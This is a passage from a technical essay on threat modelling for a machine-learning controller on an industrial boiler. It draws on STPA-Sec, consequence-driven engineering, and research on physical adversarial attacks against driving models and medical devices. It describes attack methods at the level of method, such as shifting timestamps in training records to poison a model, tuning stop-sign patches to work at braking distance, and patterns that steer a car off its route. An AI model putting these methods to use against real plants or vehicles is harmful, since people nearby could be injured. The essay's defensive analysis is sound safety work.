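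Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, applied this reasoning to security. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deliberate attacks. It focuses more on the structure that let the system become vulnerable than on the threat that triggers a loss. For the boiler, an analyst would be more concerned with why one flame picture can keep the fuel valve open than with who might forge it.

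Starting from the accidents to be prevented can lead to simpler defences. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter could have prevented the damage however the false command arrived, and it would also have protected the centrifuges if an operator had set the speed too high by mistake.

### From losses to commands

The first step in STPA-Sec is to name the losses that the owner cannot accept. For the boiler, these are death or injury (L-1) and serious damage to the plant (L-2).

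Next come the hazards. The *STPA Handbook* recommends no more than about seven to ten, worded as states of the whole system. "The flame camera fails" is therefore a cause, not a hazard. The boiler has four hazards, one for each accident:

- H-1: The steam pressure is higher than the vessel can bear.
- H-2: The furnace contains unburned fuel.
- H-3: The boiler burns fuel with too little air.
- H-4: The tubes are hotter than they can bear.

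All four can lead to L-1, and all except H-3 can lead to L-2. The engineer turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, for example "the furnace must not contain unburned fuel". A constraint shouldn't name a solution at this stage, because that could rule out a better one.

The third step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get. Commands point down and feedback points up. The operator is above the controller, which is above the fuel valve and the air damper. Each controller, human or machine, also has a "process model", meaning its current picture of the process, such as "the burner is lit". (This is separate from the machine-learning model.)

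The diagram alone can expose a flaw. The boiler's operator is supposed to take over when the controller goes wrong, but the operator's screen shows only what the controller reports.

### Four ways for one command to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context matters because nobody would design in a command that was always dangerous. The handbook gives four ways for a command to be unsafe, which look like this for "more fuel":

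| How the command is unsafe | On the boiler | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The fuel flow is too low to keep the flame alight, and the controller does not raise it. The flame goes out with the valve still partly open | H-2 |
| Given | The controller adds fuel when the burner is out | H-2 |
| Given | The controller adds fuel when the pressure is already at its limit | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller adds fuel before it has opened the air damper further | H-3 |
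| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The controller keeps adding fuel after the tubes have reached their temperature limit | H-4 |

The safety system would probably prevent the rupture in the third row. The handbook keeps such commands on the list because a safeguard may fail, and because the command is unwanted even if the safeguard works. This worst-case rule suits security, since an attacker can disable the safeguard first.

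### Tracing two commands back to the model

In the last step, the engineer writes scenarios that explain why the controller would give an unsafe command, or why the equipment would not carry out a safe one. For security, the engineer also considers how someone could falsify, block, delay or read the information involved.

**Fuel into a dark furnace** traces back to the AI model's inputs. The controller gives this command when its process model shows that the burner is lit and the boiler is too cold. The burner status comes from the camera and is false. Someone may have put an object in view or forged the picture, or an intruder may be holding back new pictures so that the controller keeps using an old one. The AI model could also mistake a glowing furnace wall for a flame, even without an attacker.

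The second comes from the thermometer and is true. The engineer can now see that the controller responds to a falling temperature only by adding fuel, even though the flame may have gone out. A new rule could stop the fuel if the temperature keeps falling while the valve is open. The engineer would have to set the limit carefully, because the temperature may also dip when the factory suddenly draws more steam.

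**Fuel before air** can be traced to the training data. Every input is accurate at the time of this accident, so the engineer has to look at what the model learned. When the factory needs more steam, the controller should open the air damper before the fuel valve. The model learned this order from past records. If someone with access to the data store shifts the recorded times of the damper settings a few seconds later, fuel will seem to come first, and the next version of the model may learn that order.

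A range check would miss this, because every setting in the records is normal. An acceptance test at a constant load could miss it too, because the order matters only when the load changes. Two badly synchronised clocks could cause the same error by accident. The engineer could compare the records with a separate log, or add a fixed rule that limits the fuel to what the current air flow can burn. The rule would work whether the error was deliberate or accidental, but if it runs on the same controller as the model, an intruder who takes over the controller could delete it.

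### Designing the accident out

Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) deals with that intruder. Idaho National Laboratory assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network they target. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, go further and assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the process and can get the necessary equipment. The team can then concentrate on what the attacker could do. It works in four phases:

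1. Choose the worst events that someone could cause by digital means.
2. Map the systems, people and suppliers involved in each event, and look for places where the organisation trusts something without checking it.
3. Work out in detail how an attacker would cause the event, including what they would need to know and where they could find it.
4. Remove the possibility of the event, or failing that, make the attack harder, easier to detect or easier to recover from.

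In the first phase, the team also considers human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters, then drops any event that nobody could bring about digitally. It scores each remaining event from 0 to 5 on six criteria, which it weights by importance:

**severity = 100 × (sum of weight × score) ÷ (sum of weight × 5)**

In an example from the electricity industry, the duration of the outage, the area affected and the breadth of the attack each have a weight of 3. Confidence in the restored system and safety each have a weight of 2, and cost has a weight of 1. Freeman and colleagues apply these weights to a real accident in which a power plant lost its control system and its oil pumps failed to start, damaging a steam turbine. Repairs and lost income came to $42 million. The event scores 38 out of 70 points, or 54%.

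These weights would be a poor choice for the boiler. An accident that killed several people but scored zero on everything else would get 10 points, or 14% of the maximum. Increasing the safety weight to 3 would raise that only to 20%. Freeman and colleagues tell each organisation to set its own criteria and weights, but the boiler's owner would do better to keep every event that could kill someone, whatever its score.

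The fourth phase is the most distinctive. Freeman and colleagues reserve the word "protection" for a measure that makes the event impossible by digital means. Their example is a tank that a computer-controlled pump could overfill. A separate float switch physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, so an attacker who controls the computer still can't cause the overflow. The boiler could have similar protections:

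| Accident | Possible protection |
|---|---|
| The boiler ruptures | A pressure switch without software cuts the power to the fuel valve, which springs shut |
| Unburned fuel explodes | An ultraviolet flame detector without software cuts the same power when the flame goes out |
| Carbon monoxide reaches people | A mechanical link keeps the fuel valve from opening further than the air damper allows |
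| Tubes burst | A temperature switch on the tubes cuts the power to the fuel valve |

The link would prevent the fuel-before-air accident whether the cause was poisoned data, a badly set clock or an attack that nobody has thought of. The strongest argument for starting from accidents is that the engineer can block an attack without having listed it.

Protections have limits, though. Someone in the boiler house could bypass a switch or shine an ultraviolet lamp at the detector. A mechanical link also restricts how finely the model can adjust the air, and fine adjustment may be why the factory bought the model. Freeman and colleagues accept that a protection may be impractical and warn that any design change can introduce new risks.

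Idaho National Laboratory carries out its own projects with organisations critical to national security, according to its *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021). A factory would therefore probably have to work from the published guides. It should also keep the results secure, because the second and third phases produce a map that an attacker could use.

### False data in medical devices

Medical devices are a good test of STPA-Sec because the manufacturer often doesn't control the whole system. A patient may connect a dosing app to one company's glucose meter and another company's insulin pump. If someone alters the meter's reading on its way to the app, the app's model can work as designed and still recommend a fatal dose.

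In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) manually examined 15 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For 11 of them, they found known weaknesses in the connected equipment that would let an attacker feed the model false data. They judged that wrong outputs from nine devices could be fatal. However, they had to guess the learning method of about half the devices, because manufacturers do not always publish it.

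Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary either had no information about a security assessment or described one that the researchers considered inadequate. A manufacturer may have done more than its summary shows, and recent summaries mention security more often.

Several of the same researchers then built a tool to automate the work. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, leave the losses, hazards and control structure to the manufacturer, who knows the device, and automate the search for attacks in three steps:

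1. SAMD extracts the technologies in the device and its connected equipment from the documents, such as Bluetooth or an operating system.
2. It looks up the ten most recent entries for each technology in a public database of known vulnerabilities. A language model keeps those that could let someone insert or alter the model's input.
3. Another prompt turns each remaining vulnerability into a scenario with five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

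They tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. It found all 30 technologies named in the documents and retrieved 165 vulnerabilities:

| Device | Purpose | Vulnerabilities SAMD kept | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects eye disease in people with diabetes | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
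| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |
| **Total** | | **57** | **36** | |

So 63% of the vulnerabilities SAMD kept were relevant. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 it rejected and found no mistakes, but a sample that small could easily miss a few.

SAMD wrote scenarios only for the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two other language models judged them, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. Hallajiyan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3%, which gives each device equal weight. Across all scenarios, accuracy was 89% (32 of 36). The two models checked whether each scenario was consistent with the device and the vulnerability, but nobody carried out the attacks.

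SAMD took about three minutes for IDx-DR, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a final human review.

SAMD would help less with the boiler. It could find a known flaw in the camera's software, but not an object in front of the lens, which a vulnerability database wouldn't list. It would also miss the altered training records, because it covers only false data during use. Although SAMD uses the control structure from STPA-Sec, its search starts from the parts, so it misses some of the same threats as other methods that start there.

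### Extending the control structure to training

The altered training records show why the control structure should include the supplier. Few analysts did this in 2023. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and its table lists only two that modelled development as well as operation.

Their own version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data, training the model and evaluating it, and divides the model into its layers. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation, receiving rewards for good decisions. Ordinary STPA easily finds that the brake may not give the correct signal. With DeepSTPA, they traced this failure to developers' actions, such as choosing wrong training settings or designing an incomplete reward, which might leave out a secondary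 goal so that the system never learns to pursue it.

At the level of layers, their unsafe control actions include a filter that extracts too little information from an image. That is a cause of an unsafe command, and an engineer who lists causes together with commands could end up with a much longer list. The added loops are more useful. On the boiler, they would include the supplier's command "release the new version", which is unsafe if nobody has compared the training data with the factory's own log.

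The evidence for DeepSTPA is limited. Qi and colleagues compared it with an earlier STPA of emergency braking by rating each method in a few words on six points. They rated DeepSTPA as more comprehensive but high in time, cost and difficulty, while they rated STPA low on all three. They studied developers' errors, so a security team would still have to ask how someone could cause each error on purpose.

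### Expert time and attackers' techniques

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes even ordinary STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and says that developers outside traditional safety-critical fields rarely use it. The paper proposes letting language models do much of the work while people make the important decisions.

Hong and colleagues demonstrated this on an app that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. But 50 hazards is five times the handbook's suggested maximum, partly because they counted problems such as poor personalisation. The list stays short only if the owner is strict about which losses matter, and that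 is easier when the system can kill people, as a boiler can.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), by the handbook's co-author, instead offers a formal structure for writing scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers who are looking for gaps. The structure should reduce the need for experience with STPA, but not for knowledge of the plant. Someone who doesn't know that the air should increase before the fuel is unlikely to think of the accident where the fuel increases first, however good the template is.

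Security specialists also complain that the method covers too little of what attackers do. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting problems such as confidentiality and for giving little guidance on finding them, and proposes basing the analysis on data flows. For example, stealing a copy of the boiler's model creates none of the four hazards, so an engineer working back from them could easily leave model theft out.

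Young and Leveson deliberately moved the focus away from threats. They present STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security methods, for a team that includes security specialists and people who know the plant. On this view, the specialists supply the techniques once the team knows which commands are dangerous.

Those specialists have a more definite task in CCE. In the third phase, the team lists everything an attacker would have to obtain to cause the chosen event, including equipment to take apart and study. For an attack through the flame camera, that could include a copy of the model. The team therefore puts model theft back on the list as a step towards the explosion, along with the second-hand controller from which the attacker might extract the copy.

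## How physical harm changes which attacks matter

Among the four starting points, physical harm comes last in MITRE's matrices and first in STPA-Sec and CCE. The choice of starting point matters for an entry such as "an object in view passes for a flame" if the boiler has a second flame detector that would probably stop the fuel.

The argument for putting harm last is that harm depends on the plant. A false flame report may be harmless on a boiler with a second detector and deadly on one without, and a shared catalogue has to serve both. Plants also change, and an engineer who deletes the attack from the list because of the second detector may not remember to restore it when someone removes that detector five years later.

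The argument for considering harm first is that a team has many attacks to study and little time. Many attacks on learning algorithms would never move the boiler's fuel valve, and studying them all leaves less time for the few commands that can kill someone.

If an engineer can predict which wrong outputs will hurt someone, attacks that cause only harmless ones can safely be left off the list. Researchers have tested such predictions mainly on cars, where an attack's success against the model is a poor guide to what the car does.

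### Five conditions between a wrong output and an injury

A wrong output from the boiler's model injures someone only if all of these are true:

- W: the output is wrong.
- L: it stays wrong long enough to matter.
- A: the controller acts on it.
- N: no safety system stops the result.
- E: people are exposed when the accident happens.

The chance of an injury is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions already hold:

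**P(injury) = P(W) × P(L | W) × P(A | W, L) × P(N | W, L, A) × P(E | W, L, A, N)**

The vertical bar means "given that". The result is the chance of injury once an attack is in place, so it leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt one.

Suppose a contractor has put a misleading object in front of the flame camera, and the burner then goes out. The owner has added an ultraviolet flame detector that cuts off the fuel by itself. The numbers below are invented:

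| Condition | The detector fails only by accident | The attacker also interferes with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| W: the model reports a flame | 70% | 70% |
| L: the error lasts until unburned fuel has collected | 50% | 50% |
| A: the controller keeps the fuel valve open | 80% | 80% |
| N: the detector does not cut off the fuel | 1% | 60% |
| E: someone is in the boiler house | 20% | 80% |
| **Injury** | **0.056%, or about 1 in 1,800** | **13%, or about 1 in 7** |

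The formula is correct in both columns, but the first column's numbers would be wrong for an attack. The 1% comes from detectors that failed by accident, and a contractor who can reach the camera can probably reach the detector too. Exposure also rises, because the steam pressure falls while the screen still shows a flame, and a puzzled operator may walk over to look. Changing these two of the five conditions makes the risk 240 times higher.

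Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found the same problem in real sensors. They surveyed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, robots and drones, and traced how each sensor error could lead to a physical effect. Combining several sensors makes an attack much harder for someone who can fool only one. If an attack removes an obstacle from the data of a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), the camera may still detect it. But other researchers have made single objects that fool both at once, so a designer can't multiply the two failure rates. Researchers had tested only four of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against combined sensors, so the benefit of a second sensor against the other 55 is mostly a guess.

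### Stop signs that fool the model but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run a stop sign. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from the road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detection models missed them. They then put those rates into a simulator, where complete driving software tracked the sign, planned the route and controlled the car.

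The five attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of video frames when tested against the models alone, with an average of about 45%. But when Wang and colleagues tested them in a simulator at three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed, the car never ran the sign.

The attacks worked, but not at the distances where they could cause harm. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack has to keep the sign hidden until the car is closer than that. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but the model still detected it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracking software also keeps tracking a sign through a few missed frames, so an occasional miss has no effect.

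Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that decide whether the car stops. These are the results for one attack and one model:

| Measure | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the model alone | 41% | 62% |
| Car runs the sign at 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Car runs the sign at 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Car runs the sign at 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

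The result at 25 miles per hour required a further adjustment to the attack. Even with it, success against the model rose by only half, but the car went from never running the sign to running it every time at the highest speed. An engineer who had crossed the original attack off the list as harmless would have been wrong about the adjusted version.

The safe result also did not hold for pedestrians. Wang and colleagues took an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector and tested it without changes. At 35 miles per hour, the car hit the pedestrian in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

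The simulation may understate the danger of the original attacks because it removed detections at random, making each miss independent of the last. With one of the settings tested, the tracker drops a sign after six missed frames in a row. If the model misses 60% of frames independently, it has only about a 5% chance of missing any given six in a row. On a real road, the angle and lighting change little from one frame to the next, so misses probably come in runs.

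### Cars that remember

Some of the same researchers moved from simulation to cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. Their 30 test combinations drew on three published attacks, two stand-in models for designing the patterns, and two kinds of sign. They drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park.

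Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The rates in the original papers did not predict which attacks would succeed. One of the two successful methods had a reported rate of 19%, while a method with a reported rate of 90% failed on every car.

Three of the four cars stored the signs they detected. If one of these cars detected a sign for one second and the researchers then hid it for a minute, the car still displayed it at the right place. An attacker hiding a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

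Suppose there are ten such moments, each independent of the others. A pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it at all ten only 35% of the time. A fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once in 65% of drives. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in this way, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

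In this experiment, the cars travelled at 5 miles per hour, and the researchers recorded whether the sign appeared on the display, not whether the car braked. The results are strong evidence that attacks often fail to transfer from academic models to commercial products, but they cover only the first two conditions for harm.

### How long the error has to last

A simulation by Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, isolates the second condition. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. With two pedestrians, each wore half of the picture. The table shows how many times out of ten the car came to a full stop for a sign that wasn't there:

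| Pedestrians | Standing still | Walking alongside the car |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the attack pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Two, with plain shirts | 0 | 1 |
| Two, with an ordinary flower picture | 0 | 3 |
| Two, with the attack pattern | 0 | 5 |

The standing pair produced slightly more false reports of stop signs than the walking pair, about 26 per run compared with 22. But the walking pair stayed in view, so the false reports kept slowing the car on its way to the junction. Ranking the two attacks by the number of wrong outputs would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

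Ten runs are too few to show that the attack pattern beats the ordinary flower. But if the flower works, an attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning.

The experiment also shows how much an attack's effect depends on whether the controller acts on the output. Of the 27 driving programs available to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, only one reliably stopped at real stop signs. The others were immune to the attack because they did not reliably respond to stop signs anyway. The researchers suspect that these programs learned to neglect stop signs because the benchmark they competed on only lightly penalises running one.

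Benchmarks of this kind can also hide harm by combining progress and safety in one score. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on complete driving systems in simulation, uses a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits someone and finishes the route therefore scores 50%, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. The boiler's engineer should ask a supplier for separate results for each kind of failure, since an overall score could give a steam shortage and an explosion the same weight.

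Other recent tests report more crashes under attack, but their figures should be compared with how often the same systems fail without an attack. In *Off the Rails* (2026), software that plans a car's path from camera images had a collision rate of 38.4% when the attacker changed the pixels directly, and 13.6% with a single patch that had to work in every scene. On one recorded drive, two of the planners had a collision rate of 16.7% without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found only three or four additional collisions from successful attacks on driving models that reason before they act. One of these models often left the road without an attack, and an attack sometimes replaced one accident with another.

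A record that follows a single attack through every condition is more useful than a total number of collisions, because an engineer can see from it where a safeguard would have stopped the sequence. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) provides such a record for false messages between simulated vehicles. In one run, a stationary vehicle sent a false report of its speed. The vehicle behind received it, and its software requested a speed of 18 metres per second. The vehicle's control system selected that command, and the vehicle sped up and hit the sender two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second.

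There is much less evidence of this kind for industrial plants. Two studies used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), an attack on the sensors pushed the reactor's pressure past its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals, which could make the reactor explode. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) measured attacks by lost production, because the plant shuts down when it passes such a limit. A similar attack could therefore cause an explosion or a shutdown, depending on whether the safety system works.

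Together, the tests support ranking the attacks on the boiler's list by harm, but not deleting an attack because it failed one test, because a small improvement in the attack can turn a harmless error into an accident. For each attack ranked low, the engineer should write down which of the five conditions stops it, so that a later change to that part of the boiler prompts another review of the attack.

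### Attacks through the world

Ranking attacks by physical harm raises the priority of those that reach the model through its surroundings, because false sensor input can lead directly to a command without the attacker entering any network. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2026) focuses on attacks of this kind on autonomous vehicles, in which the attacker alters the environment and may cause the whole vehicle to fail.

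An attack that causes physical harm can use simple means. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is, because repeated patterns confuse the software that estimates depth from camera images. An ordinary fence or grating might cause the same error by accident, so safety engineers also have a reason to test for it.

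An attack through the physical world could put a passenger in serious danger without causing a crash. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that steer it along a different route. The attack diverted 34 of 39 simulated journeys to a place the attacker had chosen. Both cars were meant to obey the traffic rules throughout, so a monitor that checks only for collisions and traffic offences would probably not detect the attack.

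The engineer should list what each of the boiler's sensors responds to and who can get close enough to change it. To find out afterwards what happened, the factory would need to keep the pictures themselves and a record of who entered the boiler house.

### False alarms and needless shutdowns

The list should also include errors on the cautious side, such as needless stops, because these can cause injuries too. For a boiler, a needless stop is usually much safer than an explosion. But in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, Richman (2026) describes test drivers at Waymo and Zoox who were injured by sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres, some badly enough to miss months of work. No attacker was involved, but anyone who could trigger the same braking on purpose could cause similar injuries.

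*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attack on cars that share sensor data, in which one car sends false information to another. The victim braked on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost about half its speed within a second. The same method also made the victim brake dangerously late for a stopped vehicle in 4 of 10 runs. The researchers' own defence detected the attack in all 22 runs, so checking incoming data may remove much of this risk.

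An attacker can also use a false obstacle that is some distance from the victim. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is hard to make a lidar detect a fake car directly in front of the victim, and that a fake car further away is more practical if it appears to move. The victim's software then predicts a collision and brakes hard.

When the boiler shuts down needlessly, the factory loses its steam, which may matter if another process depends on it for heating. The operator also has to clear the furnace of unburned fuel and relight the burner at each restart, so repeated shutdowns create more chances for a mistake. After a week of false alarms, someone may be tempted to bypass the detector.

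Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. If the controller cuts off the fuel after a single picture without a flame, an attacker can stop the boiler by blocking the camera for a moment. If it waits for ten consecutive pictures without a flame, brief interference won't stop the boiler, but fuel will flow into an unlit furnace for longer. The engineer has to base the delay on how quickly unburned fuel becomes dangerous, then list the attacks that can still cause either error.

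### The safety system and the operator's view

Attacks on the last defences gain the most importance. In the first column of the boiler calculation, an attacker who perfected the object in front of the camera would raise the probability of the first condition from 70% to 100%, and the chance of injury from 0.056% to 0.08%. Disabling the ultraviolet detector would raise the probability of the fourth condition from 1% to 60%, making injury 60 times as likely. The strongest safeguard is therefore the most valuable target, even if attacking it doesn't involve machine learning.

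A disabled detector matters only when the burner goes out, whether an attacker or a fault put it out. The list should therefore pair each attack on the safety system with the wrong outputs that system is meant to catch, because an attacker could combine the two, as the Triton intruders could have.

An operator is a safeguard only if they have accurate information and enough time to act. A display that shows false data deprives them of accurate information, and some attacks take effect too quickly for them to respond. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made an automated steering system leave its lane before a driver could react, so even an alert driver could not be expected to prevent it.

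The boiler's engineer can make the same comparison by measuring how long unburned fuel takes to reach a dangerous level and how long an operator takes to notice the problem and switch to manual control. If the operator is slower, manual control should not lower the attack's rank. A separate display connected directly to the sensors would make the operator quicker and harder to deceive.

### The model's place in the plant

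CISA and its partners use the Purdue levels to describe where AI is useful in a plant. The levels also indicate how many of the conditions for harm an attacker still has to meet after fooling the model. The first two columns summarise the agencies' examples, and the other two apply them to the boiler:

| Purdue level | Uses of AI in the guidance | At the boiler | What a wrong output can do |
|---|---|---|---|
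| 0: field devices | Producing data for training and for spotting deviations | Sensors and camera | A false reading can mislead every model above |
| 1: local controllers | Detecting anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a safe state | The model that sets fuel and air | It moves the valve within moments |
| 2: local supervision | Warning operators about early signs of faults | A model that watches for overheating tubes | The operator gets no warning, or too many |
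| 3: site-wide supervision | Predicting maintenance; advising operators | A model that schedules tube inspections | An inspection comes too late, and a tube bursts weeks afterwards |
| 4–5: business networks | Improving workflows; analysing plant and office data | A language model that plans steam production | People receive a bad plan and may notice |

At level 1, the model's output becomes a command almost immediately. At the higher levels, a person usually has to accept a recommendation first, which leaves more time and another chance to catch an error. The same evasion attack should therefore rank higher against the boiler's controller than against the model that schedules inspections.

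This works only if the engineer judges the model by what it can command, not where it runs. A language model on the business network with permission to change the boiler's settings is as dangerous as one inside the controller, and probably easier for an outsider to reach. The US National Security Agency's summary of the guidance (NSA, 2025) lists pushing data out to a separate AI system among the main protections. That keeps the model from sending commands to the equipment, provided nobody later adds a connection back for convenience.

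An attack on a model can cause physical harm even if the model doesn't control equipment directly. If a model predicts generator failures, as in the agencies' example, an attacker could make a worn part look sound. The damage would develop slowly, but the operator might have no reason to suspect it.

### Failsafes and decisions about safety

CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a way back to traditional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set thresholds for switching, such as when the model's performance falls too low, and to plan how to bypass or replace the model. They also advise operators to add the new ways the AI system can fail to their existing safety and incident procedures.

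For the boiler, the fallback could be a simple controller with fixed rules for fuel and air. It would limit the effect of poisoned training data because it learns nothing. It might not help against a false flame picture. If the switch to the fallback depends on the model's performance, it may never happen, because a confident report of a healthy flame looks like good performance. The switch should depend on something the model can't influence, such as the ultraviolet detector or a mismatch between fuel flow and heat produced.

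The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A procedure that falls back on an operator to light a burner manually offers little protection if that operator has not done so for two years. The agencies recommend maintaining manual skills and training staff to check the model against other evidence, including vibration readings and their own senses.

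The guidance is strictest about safety decisions. It warns against giving them to language models because AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own. It keeps people responsible for physical safety, but this doesn't rule out automatic shutdowns. The agencies count some conventional safety systems as AI that doesn't learn, and a system with a fixed pressure limit can still shut equipment down without waiting for an operator.

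The boiler's cut-off should therefore stay separate from the model, with its own sensor and no setting that the model can change. The threat list should also have separate entries for the fallback. An attacker might stop the system from switching to it, alter its fixed rules before anyone needs them, or force the boiler onto it during a night shift when nobody present knows how to run it.

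## What evidence should put an attack on the list

An engineer who lists an attack on the boiler's fallback controller probably can't name anyone who has carried one out. Some security teams would remove the entry for that reason, while others would keep it because even the first such attack could kill people.

The case for listing only recorded attacks is that time and money are limited. Researchers have published more attacks on learning algorithms than a factory could test, and many fail outside the laboratory. Only 2 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars worked. Intruders still reach industrial equipment by easier routes. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has been attacking controllers in water systems, energy and government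 facilities since at least March 2026. The group used the manufacturers' own configuration software, so it needed no software flaw. A factory whose controller is open to the internet would spend its money better on securing that controller than on studying optimised flame pictures.

Attacks can also enter the record quickly. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), published on 7 April, warns about what appears to be the same campaign. An owner who listed only recorded attacks could have added this one within weeks.

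One reason to list attacks that nobody has yet carried out is that the first one could cause an explosion that harms people in the boiler house. Another is that few plants have let a model control a burner for long, so there is little history to consult.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose 1,000 boilers have run for two years with a model like this one, and nobody has recorded a successful attack on any of them. If something has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 boiler-years, that limit is 0.15% per boiler per year, or about 3% over a boiler's 20-year life.

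This assumes that every attack becomes public. If only one in ten does, the limit rises to 1.5% a year, or about 26% over 20 years.

Whether the limit is low enough depends on what the defence costs. Suppose an explosion would cost $10 million, including a value for the lives lost, and each defence works perfectly for 20 years. A $10,000 mechanical link between the fuel valve and the air damper is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 0.005% a year. A $1 million redesign is worth buying only if the chance is above 0.5% a year. If every attack were reported, the clean record would justify rejecting the redesign but not the link. If only one attack in ten were reported, it would justify rejecting neither.

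The rule also assumes a steady rate, which is reasonable for valves wearing out but not for attacks, because attackers may all switch to a new target in the same month. A clean record can therefore justify turning down an expensive defence, but it is a poor reason to remove the attack from the list.

### MITRE's maturity ratings

MITRE's answer for ATLAS is to include attacks with different amounts of evidence and label them. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity ratings:

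- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realised: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

MITRE's release notes define these levels but don't give the number of techniques in each. Cunningham and Dotter describe a newer filter that sorts the matrix by maturity, so an engineer can start with the realised techniques and still see the others.

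There appear to be no realised cases of attacks that reach a model through its physical surroundings. Both ATLAS case studies for Physical Environment Access are exercises, which makes the technique "demonstrated" under MITRE's definitions. The closest real attacks are probably the attempts to fool ID.me's face checks, which involved no machinery.

The same scale can be extended to the whole of the boiler's list, including the attacks that ATLAS does not cover:

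| Attack on the boiler | Best evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the program of the safety system | The Triton intruders did this at a petrochemical plant | Realised |
| Placing an object that passes for a flame | MITRE's red team fooled a commercial face-identification service with a physical pattern | Demonstrated |
| Falsifying readings to push the pressure past its limit | Researchers did this to a simulated chemical reactor | Feasible |
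| Shifting the training records so that the model adds fuel before air | An argument from the way the model learns | None |

The last attack came from working back from an accident, and nobody has tried it. ATLAS has no maturity rating for an attack like this, so the engineer needs to add a fourth label, such as "argued". Without one, a team that sorts its list by maturity will lose the attacks it found by studying its own plant.

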